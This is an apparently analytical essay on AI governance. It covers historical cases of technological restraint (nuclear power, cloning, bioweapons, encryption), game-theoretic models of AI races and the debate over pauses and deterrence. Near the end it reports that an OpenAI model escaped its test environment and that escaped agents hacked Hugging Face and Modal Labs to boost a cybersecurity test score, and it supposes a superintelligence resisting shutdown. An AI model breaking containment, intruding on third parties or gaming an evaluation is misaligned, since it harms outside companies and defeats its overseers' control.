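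Other countries refused more openly. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany also decided to give up nuclear power after Fukushima, and closed its last plants in 2023. Closing half of Germany's plants cost more than $3 billion a year, including the damage from extra carbon emissions, and caused about 1,100 deaths a year. France gets around 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, but any advantage this gave it was never large enough to force Italy to follow.

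In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease by chance. Bioethicists proposed such trials for Covid-19 in March 2020. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that the trials would have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved at least 720,000 years of life for every month gained. A young, healthy volunteer's risk of death was later estimated at about 1 in 250,000. Yet British researchers did not infect their first volunteers until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

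AI Impacts blames the incentives of the boards that review medical research. If a volunteer dies, people blame the board that approved the trial, but they rarely blame a board for deaths that an earlier vaccine could have prevented. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, points to timing. Estimates of the time needed to prepare a challenge trial ranged from a few months to a year or more. Pfizer and Moderna began large ordinary trials in July 2020 and had results by November, helped by public money and the wide spread of the virus. If Rosenheck is right, the companies mostly turned down a method that would have been slower for them, though better preparation before the pandemic might have made it faster.

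Human cloning once seemed inevitable to many people. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Bill Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that *Wired* magazine announced in February 2001 that someone would clone a human within 12 months. No case has been confirmed since. Karpf points out that Dolly took 277 attempts, and that a rogue team would have needed money, equipment and colleagues willing to end their careers. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the bans succeeded simply because hardly anyone wants to clone people. Cloning offers nobody a quick advantage, so it can't refute the narrower claim, but it does show that confident predictions of inevitability can be badly wrong.

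Countries have a mixed record of restraint in weapons. President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role only in 1992.

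The convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains that inspection is difficult partly because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who look closely enough to tell what it is making may also learn trade secrets. Still, Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against these weapons has slowed their spread. America also gave up less than it might seem, because it kept its nuclear weapons.

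The American government's attempt to control strong encryption failed more completely. Arms-export rules classified cryptographic techniques as a "defense article" until 1996, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But code is very easy to copy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Supporters later printed its code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers.

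### What made the difference?

The table compares the six cases with AI. The entries are rough, and people could reasonably dispute several of them.

| | Substitutes | How quickly it brings an advantage | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geoengineering** | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost | Months to years | Large countries | Easy at full scale | None yet | Delay |
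| **Nuclear power** | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Years to decades | Dozens of countries | Easy | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Refusal in some countries |
| **Challenge trials** | Ordinary trials | Months | A few companies and governments | Easy | Abuses in earlier medical research | Delay of about a year |
| **Human cloning** | Other ways to have children | Decades | A few laboratories | Hard at first | Many failures in animals | Refusal so far |
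| **Biological weapons** | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Uncertain | Many countries | Hard | Sverdlovsk | Refusal by most, secret cheating by one superpower |
| **Strong encryption** | Weaker encryption | Immediate | Anyone with a computer | Very hard | Little | Failed control |
| **The most capable AI** | Weaker AI, for many purposes | Perhaps months | A few companies now, probably more later | Fairly easy in training, hard in use | Some incidents, no catastrophe | Undecided |

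Six cases are too few to show which of the five factors matters most. Sandberg looked at a wider range of bans, including those on margarine and file sharing, and found that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret or have strong reasons to want it. None of the bans Sandberg studied worked completely.

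AI is a little like nuclear power while a company is training a model, because training needs scarce resources, and a little like encryption afterwards, because the finished model is easy to copy. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Mechanize founder) writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the people who can push the field forward are also rare, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that most of the work takes place in the United States. But a finished model is a set of files, and the best openly released models take up about one terabyte, so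 a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Training will also become easier to hide. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors would miss a cluster of 100. The hidden cluster would be enough to train the model after a little over six years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster one.

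It is easier to find a large data centre than to tell what it is being used for, because it may run commercial products, research and military programmes side by side. Daley therefore considers data centres harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can see, but easier than biotechnology. An inspector checking how a company uses its chips could also learn how it trains its best models.

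AI looks harder to hold back on the first two factors. Weaker AI is a good substitute for many purposes, and the restrictions Peter Barnett describes would let people keep using today's systems, but it won't do for someone who wants to stay ahead of a rival. Maas observes that countries and companies found it easier to drop a technology when it took a long time to develop and offered nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model and use it to help build the next.

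People have seen less harm from AI than from nuclear power, but it might not take much to turn them against it. The Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to abandon nuclear power. Some focus groups reacted similarly when they heard that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment in 2026. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa, warns that such reactions are hard to steer. Chernobyl was a good reason to build safer reactors, but much of the public concluded that there shouldn't be any.

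Korzekwa also gives a reason AI would be harder to hold back than any of these comparisons suggest. Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds fewer reduces the risk even if its neighbour builds more. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as effective as it has been with nuclear power would still fail.

None of the six cases clearly contradicts the claim that people can't refuse large, quick advantages. Nuclear power would have paid off slowly. Challenge trials could have saved many lives quickly, but Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by releasing a vaccine two months earlier. For Korzekwa, the question of who would have gained is the biggest reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation.

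Nuclear weapons are a better test, because they can give a country an enormous advantage over a neighbour without them. Maas reports that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Individual governments can therefore turn down a very large military advantage, though some did so under pressure or because an ally promised to protect them. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, so this is not an example of every capable government refusing, which might be necessary to keep anyone from building dangerous AI. Nor does it prove that they never could all refuse, since governments have rarely made a serious joint attempt before anyone had the technology.

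### Did people only give up what didn't work?

A determinist could say that people drop a technology when it disappoints them and then describe this as restraint. Some cases look like this. In 1977 governments agreed to ban harmful military uses of weather modification, but American cloud seeding in the Vietnam War had been unreliable. Sandberg notes that useful weather weapons still don't exist. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol ones in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time seem a simpler explanation.

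Maas replies that people often make the opposite mistake too, assuming in hindsight that a promising weapon could never have worked when a state in fact gave it up because of a treaty or public pressure. In a few of Maas's cases, worries about risk or international standing seem to have been the main reason for restraint. It is therefore better to ask what the people involved believed about the technology at the time than whether it looks promising now.

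Restraint can also make a technology disappointing. Nuclear reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them, just as solar panels did later. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led American companies to build fewer reactors and learn less, and nuclear power stayed expensive. Earlier decisions thus helped create the high cost that now seems a good practical reason not to build more. Restraint may have less of this effect on AI. A company can improve a model by using it inside its own laboratory, so keeping products off the market might not slow development much.

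The best evidence from inside the field suggests that people mostly abandon AI projects for practical reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI controversies and incidents and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of these, but 77 of the systems were already in use, and a database of controversies naturally contains many ethical ones. The paper therefore also surveyed people who work on AI, who described 17 projects that their organisations had dropped or, in their view, should have dropped. Technical and other development problems played a part in 14 of the 17, and ethical concerns in three.

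The survey is very small, and neither source includes a company giving up a lead in the most capable AI. But it supports the determinist's suspicion that much apparent restraint is really disappointment with the technology. Practical reasons can also persuade a company to hold back when it doesn't share its critics' worries. Stanford researchers withdrew a language model called Alpaca after critics complained that it spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. Chappidi and Singh suggest stressing the likely costs of lawsuits and investigations to organisations considering a risky system.

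Organisations also often abandon a system only in part or for a time. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. Several people in the survey said their organisations would probably return to a dropped project when they had more time or staff.

Maas argues that we underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because a weapon that a government uses is much easier to remember than one it decided not to build. That is probably true, and some successes may have left no public record. But secrecy can also hide failures. Anyone who counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a complete success in 1978 would have been wrong, and couldn't easily have found out. So the likelihood of forgotten successes isn't enough to conclude that restraint usually works.

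### What a delay can be worth

Many of these refusals may turn out to be delays. Japan returned to guns after two centuries, and Italy could still build reactors. Sandberg discusses Nick Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is physically achievable, as long as science and technology don't effectively stop. If this is true, people can only delay dangerous AI.

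But a delay can be valuable, partly because it can change the order in which inventions arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why Europeans had to cross the Atlantic before anyone had developed vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed in the Americas, even though people would have ended up with the same two technologies.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what a pause in AI development could achieve. In its main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Each year of ordinary safety research multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. If researchers had an extra year before any of the danger began, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about

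1 − (1 − 0.75)<sup>0.36</sup> ≈ 39%.

Gan chose the inputs to match a scenario in which safety measures bring the risk down to 40%, so the result isn't evidence about the real risk. The model is more useful for showing what the benefit of a pause depends on. Researchers have to learn things during the pause that will also make later, stronger systems safer. If they learn nothing, developers will face the same danger when they start again. Systems already in use can also cause a catastrophe during the pause, so the benefit also depends on how capable they are when it begins.

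Even if researchers learned nothing during a delay, people would have more years before a catastrophe. But a delay could also lead to deaths, as the estimates for Covid-19 vaccines illustrate. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people it could have saved will die waiting for it. How long a delay should be therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, how quickly safety research progresses and how much good AI would do in the meantime.

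A pause may also become harder to maintain. In Gan's model, the number of chips keeps growing while two rival countries hold back, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could advance faster the later it did so. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, which would leave the leader much less time to notice and respond. In one example, both countries have good reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or for 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

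These numbers are also illustrative, but they suggest that governments should use the early part of a pause to make the rest easier to enforce. Peter Barnett recommends starting even sooner, by keeping track of chips while most are still in a few large data centres. Governments could do this before deciding whether they will ever need to stop anyone. Some later changes, such as the public release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse. Italy could close its reactors years after building them, but the American government had no way to recall PGP once people abroad had copies.

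## When does competition leave a real choice?

Italy could close its own reactors but not France's. Similarly, a company or country that gives up dangerous AI cannot make others do the same, so whether "we could stop" is true depends on who "we" are.

### Who could stop?

Many philosophers think that people ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) suggest that an action is feasible if the person would have a reasonable chance of success if they tried. They argue that this takes more than possibility. Someone with no medical training might perform a successful brain operation by extraordinary luck, but the operation isn't feasible for them. An action can also be feasible when it is unlikely to happen. A father who is too lazy to get up for his daughter's hockey game will almost certainly miss it, although nothing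 is stopping him from going.

They apply this to groups such as governments and companies too. They also warn that people who say "we ought to" often mean particular other people, and that the group "we" refers to can grow or shrink in the middle of an argument.

For AI labs, "we could stop" can mean at least three things:

1. Each lab could stop its own work.
2. All the labs could stop together.
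3. All the labs would stop if they tried.

Each lab could almost certainly stop its own work, since its executives can cancel a training run. But one lab stopping prevents a catastrophe only if no other lab causes one. And even if each lab could stop, it doesn't follow that all of them could stop together. Any one person in a full theatre could leave within ten seconds, but the whole audience couldn't, because people would block each other's way. Labs don't block each other like this, so they probably could all stop. They may never try, though, and it is less clear whether they would succeed if they did, because they might disagree about what counts as stopping or be unable to tell whether the others had stopped.

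In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Stemplowska (2016) explains in *Feasibility* that they distinguish hard constraints, which nobody can overcome, from soft ones, which people can change. An outcome is feasible if it breaks no hard constraint, and it becomes more feasible as people become more likely to achieve it if they try, given the soft constraints. Competition between labs is a soft constraint, so it can make stopping less feasible without ruling it out.

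Stemplowska points out a problem with judging what is feasible for a group by how likely its members are to succeed "if they try". If everyone on Earth tried to touch their own nose next Tuesday, nearly all of them would succeed. By these definitions, this is highly feasible for humanity, and more feasible than scoring a planned goal is for a football team, which seems wrong. Assuming that everyone tries would also make a worldwide halt to AI look easy.

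Stemplowska proposes asking whether any incentive would lead an individual to try to do something and probably succeed. The question is also useful for labs, because fines, treaties and fear of disaster are all incentives. But Stemplowska counts any conceivable incentive, even immortality, whereas a government needs one that somebody can actually offer.

Stemplowska also borrows a distinction between difficulty and cost from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult, whereas kissing a frog is easy but costly, because it is disgusting. When a lab says it "can't" slow down, it usually means that slowing down would cost it too much, and that cost depends on what its rivals do.

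### Two labs, two speeds

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose two labs each choose to develop AI fast or carefully, without knowing the other's choice. Winning the race is worth 1 to a lab. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time. The probability of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 20% if both are fast. Each lab loses *L* in a disaster, whoever caused it. These numbers are illustrative.

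A lab's payoff is its chance of winning minus *L* times the probability of disaster:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Your lab is careful** | 0.5 − 0.02*L* | 0.1 − 0.15*L* |
| **Your lab is fast** | 0.9 − 0.15*L* | 0.5 − 0.20*L* |

If the rival is careful, going fast raises your chance of winning by 40 percentage points and the risk of disaster by 13. Going fast is the better choice if 0.4 is more than 0.13*L*, which means *L* is below about 3.1. If the rival is fast, going fast still raises your chance of winning by 40 points, from 10% to 50%, but it adds only 5 points of risk, because the rival has already created most of the danger. Going fast is then the better choice if *L* is below 8.

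| Cost of disaster | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a fast rival | Stable outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* below 3.1 | Fast | Fast | Both fast | 20% |
| *L* between 3.1 and 8 | Careful | Fast | Both careful or both fast | 2% or 20% |
| *L* above 8 | Careful | Careful | Both careful | 2% |

When *L* is below 3.1, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, but both do better when both are careful than when both are fast. If *L* is 2, each lab gets 0.46 when both are careful and 0.10 when both are fast. Yet a lab gains 0.14 by going fast if its rival is careful, and 0.30 if its rival is fast. Each lab therefore has a reason to break a promise to be careful even if it is sure that the other will keep it, so somebody has to enforce the promise.

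When *L* is between 3.1 and 8, the labs are in a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. If *L* is 5, a lab gets 0.40 when both are careful and 0.15 if it goes fast against a careful rival, so it wants to keep its promise as long as the other does. But if it expects the rival to go fast, it does better by going fast too, getting −0.50 instead of −0.65. These labs therefore need assurance that the other will be careful more than they need punishment.

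Above 8, each lab is careful out of fear of disaster, and they don't need an agreement at all.

In all three cases, the labs have the same options and can cut the risk from 20% to 2% by being careful. So it is true that they can avoid most of the danger, whether they need enforcement, assurance or nothing to make them careful. Someone who concludes from this that they will avoid it is assuming they need neither enforcement nor assurance. Concluding from competition that they won't avoid it means assuming they need enforcement.

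If disaster means extinction, it is hard to see how *L* could be below 8. A lab with an *L* of 8 would accept a one-in-nine chance of disaster for an eight-in-nine chance of winning. But a lab might still race because it thinks its own speed hardly affects the risk. If a second fast lab raised the risk from 15% to just 16%, *L* would have to be above 40 for care to be the better choice against a fast rival.

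Two labs that are both terrified of AI can still race if each is also terrified of the other winning. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −*K* instead of 0, each added percentage point in a lab's chance of winning is worth 1 + *K* times as much as before, and both boundaries rise by the same factor. If losing is as bad as winning is good, they double to about 6.2 and 16.

### More teams and more information

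Real labs can choose among many degrees of care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* with *n* teams. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

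A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, the probability of disaster is

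1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. So more teams and more enmity make disaster likelier. A higher μ makes it less likely, because capability then decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Surprisingly, information usually raises the risk too. If μ is 2 and *e* is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
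|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is just behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing expects a small cut to make only a small difference. But with low enmity and a low μ, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. And if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others.

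Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 would cut the risk from 60% to 20%. The researchers thought this ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be. AI companies now publish their scores on the same benchmarks, so they know far more about each other.

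The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, not how careful, so the result does not directly count against inspections of safety precautions. A lab in a stag hunt wants to know whether its rival is taking precautions, and that knowledge can make both labs safer. But an inspector who checks those precautions may also learn how far ahead the rival is.

The model can't tell us whether a halt is possible, because no team in it can decline to build AI. Somebody always wins.

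### How dangerous must AI be before a pact can hold?

In later models, the players can hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.

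The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a probability *x* of getting there first, where *x* is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and in a stag hunt if *c* is larger. If *x* is 10% and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, for example, the boundary is at a cost of 4. In this model one reckless country creates all the danger, so it never pays to hold back against a rival who accelerates, however bad a disaster would be. The two-lab model has a range where care always pays only because a second fast lab adds some danger of its own.

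Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, and that each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives. Normal development is then stable if it earns a country more per round than accelerating would, by at least

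(1 − *p*)/*p* × (4 − 1).

This is 0.33 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 3 if it has a 50% chance. Cooperation is therefore harder when both countries think AGI is close, which is also when they have the least time to make it safe.

A company that accelerates will usually have better products, though, so normal development may not earn more. Two countries could instead agree that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. This threat can work if both would profit more from a slow race than from a fast one, which is easier to believe because racing is expensive. In another RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds dangers that build up over time and suggests that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

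The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the chance of catastrophe would have to be "well north of 50%" before two rivals could agree not to build superintelligence. A country can keep nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear AI believe that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. If one rival built a safe superintelligence in secret, the other would have no time to respond.

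*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, replies with a simple calculation. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe AI, *D* the loss if the winner loses control, and *q* the probability of that. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative if

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Above this level the race is a stag hunt. If doom is as bad as winning is good, *q* has to exceed 50%, as Ash says. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. One reader objected that winning could be worth more than the post allows, because fast progress might let an ageing leader live almost for ever.

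The calculation answers Ash only in part. It shows when a country would keep an agreement if it were certain that the other side would too. Under the post's assumptions, a country that isn't certain should hold back only if the probability that its rival does so is more than

(1 − *q*)*W* / (*qD*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this is 100% at a *q* of 10% and 44% at 20%. So Ash's worry about secret building still matters, although *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* is right that assurance would be the hard part of such an agreement.

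### Trusting a rival you can't see

How much assurance a lab needs depends on how much it fears disaster. In the two-lab model, a lab in the stag hunt should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above

5/*L* − 0.625.

This is 80% if *L* is 3.5, 38% if *L* is 5, and 9% if *L* is 7. Convincing both labs that a disaster would be very bad can therefore reduce how much they have to trust each other.

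But neither lab can see the other's *L*. Suppose your lab's *L* is 5, and you think three in ten possible rivals would always be fast, three in ten would always be careful, and the other four in ten are like you. If labs like yours expect each other to be careful, the chance of a careful rival is 70%, so they are careful. If they expect each other to be fast, the chance is 30%, so they are fast. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, with the same values and technology. Public statements of fear may help, but a lab that plans to race also has a reason to make them, to get its rival to slow down.

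Verification, or checking whether others are keeping an agreement, gives labs better evidence than their rivals' statements. It also reduces what they lose by trusting the wrong rival. With an *L* of 5, a careful lab loses 0.15 if its rival is fast. If it could discover this early enough to speed up and recover half the loss, being careful would be worthwhile with only a 23% chance that the rival is careful too, instead of 38%.

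In a prisoner's dilemma, keeping labs careful takes both verification and punishment. If *L* is 2, a lab gains 0.14 by cheating on a careful rival. If inspectors always catch cheats, a fine of slightly more than 0.14 will deter it. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than 1.4, which is more than winning the race is worth. The fine also has to come before the race is over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to small violations, and that concrete proposals are scarce. Severe economic sanctions are the obvious starting point, but a country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to ignore them.

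More labs make all this harder. If five careful labs share the race equally, each has a 20% chance of winning. If a lone fast lab still wins 90% of the time and the risks stay the same, going fast raises its chance of winning by 70 percentage points, instead of 40 with two labs, and the prisoner's dilemma extends to an *L* of about 5.4. More labs also make it more likely that at least one doesn't care about the danger. If each lab has an independent 10% chance of not caring, that chance is 19% with two labs and 65% with ten.

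Even if everyone means well, the lab that sees the least danger may go first, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. So far, very few of these projects could afford to train one of today's best models.

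People can also lose a choice through their own actions. Brennan and Southwood discuss Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of Adams, who promises at noon to meet a friend at six but goes to a film at five, 65 minutes away from the meeting place. From then on he can't keep his promise, but only because he chose to go to the film. Labs could similarly release a model that nobody can recall, or build one that nobody can shut down. Rendall and colleagues think that if a superintelligence were determined to resist us, we could stop it only before it became superintelligent. It might then be true that we can't stop, but that would be a poor excuse because our own choices would have caused it.

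Knowing exactly when this point will come could make cooperation harder. If two labs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, both will cheat in it, because neither can be punished afterwards. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues note that patient players can cooperate if the game has no known end. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help rivals hold back, as long as they don't expect it very soon.

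### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should try to build superintelligence first. He thought a treaty would be unstable because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and afraid that the other would. In his view, a large American lead would leave time to make the systems safe and let the United States negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

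Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the idea that a large lead leaves room for caution. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to complete safety, so a team that is far enough ahead doesn't need to cut any corners. But racing to get a lead may not produce one. If two countries speed up equally, the gap between them stays the same and each has less time for precautions.

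According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down, but only by the length of the lead American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading would mean. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, factories and drones. A narrow lead on a benchmark may have little military value, and an overwhelming lead could persuade China to act before it lost the chance.

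In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account, the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would give a country a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough to dominate the world), that it matters a great deal which country gets this advantage, and that a rival is racing or probably will. They think racing is against a country's own interests even if much of this is true. They show how their arguments change the game by giving each outcome a score, of which only the order matters:

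| | Neither races | You race alone | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Doubting that the winner could dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a stag hunt. Counting the dangers isn't enough to change the game in this table, because racing alone still scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score only when both countries race, and a country that raced alone would also face a greater risk from its own AI. In the two-lab model, this risk to the lone racer turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Their argument from danger therefore seems stronger than it looks in their table.

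They list several dangers that would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do what its owners want: somebody could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, or competition could push people to hand over power gradually. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous system does little good in a country that won't stop when the system fails.

They also doubt that the winner would dominate. It might need a very large lead to do so, and its rival could steal the model or attack its data centres. If AI rapidly improved itself, the lead could grow quickly, but so could the chance that nobody controlled the result.

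Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, trying to build it first makes war between great powers more likely, along with loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Someone who doubts that AI would be so powerful can reject this argument, but then has less reason to race.

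None of this shows what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that, because they think no rival is certain to race and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Defenders of racing can reply that racing can be justified without certainty. With an *L* of 5, a lab should go fast once it thinks its rival is more than about 62% likely to go fast too.

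So it matters whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that it doesn't obviously seem to be, at least from what it says and does in public, and that talk of a race comes mostly from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. China could still have a secret programme, and companies can cut corners to win customers even if their governments aren't racing. But if Americans race because they wrongly believe China is racing, they may give China a reason to start.

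Rendall and colleagues see further problems with Aschenbrenner's plan. China might attack before the United States finished building superintelligence. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home. The government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be under control. Aschenbrenner could answer that a Chinese monopoly would have similar problems, but that is a reason to want neither country to have one.

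Some strategists would rather deter rivals than race them or trust them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a kind of enforcement without a treaty, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, first with covert action and cyberattacks and as a last resort with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but only while AI needs large data centres and only if every side already believes the threat. If better security made covert action and cyberattacks impossible, only missiles would be left, and a country might fire them at the wrong data centre. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than try to win it or slow it.

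Rendall and colleagues doubt that verification can work indefinitely, because better methods will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. They put more hope in countries sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident. A country that found a way to keep AI under control would have the same reason to tell its rivals, and could do so without waiting for anyone else to agree.

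## Have AI companies and governments shown that they can slow down?

A country can share its safety research without slowing its own work on AI, but slowing down requires a greater sacrifice. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading labs carried on. In 2026 people inside those labs made similar appeals, and governments made several agreements about AI safety. For each step, it matters whether it depended on what rivals did, whether outsiders could check it, and whether it slowed AI development.

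### A breach and an open letter

The Trump administration publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by mid-July 2026 fears about hacking had twice forced it to improvise regulation, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government was evidently willing to step in over a specific danger even though it rejected general rules.

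On 21 July OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face incident, in which its escaped agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. So a frontier developer can pause training without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong, and outsiders would have struggled to check how much work it paused.

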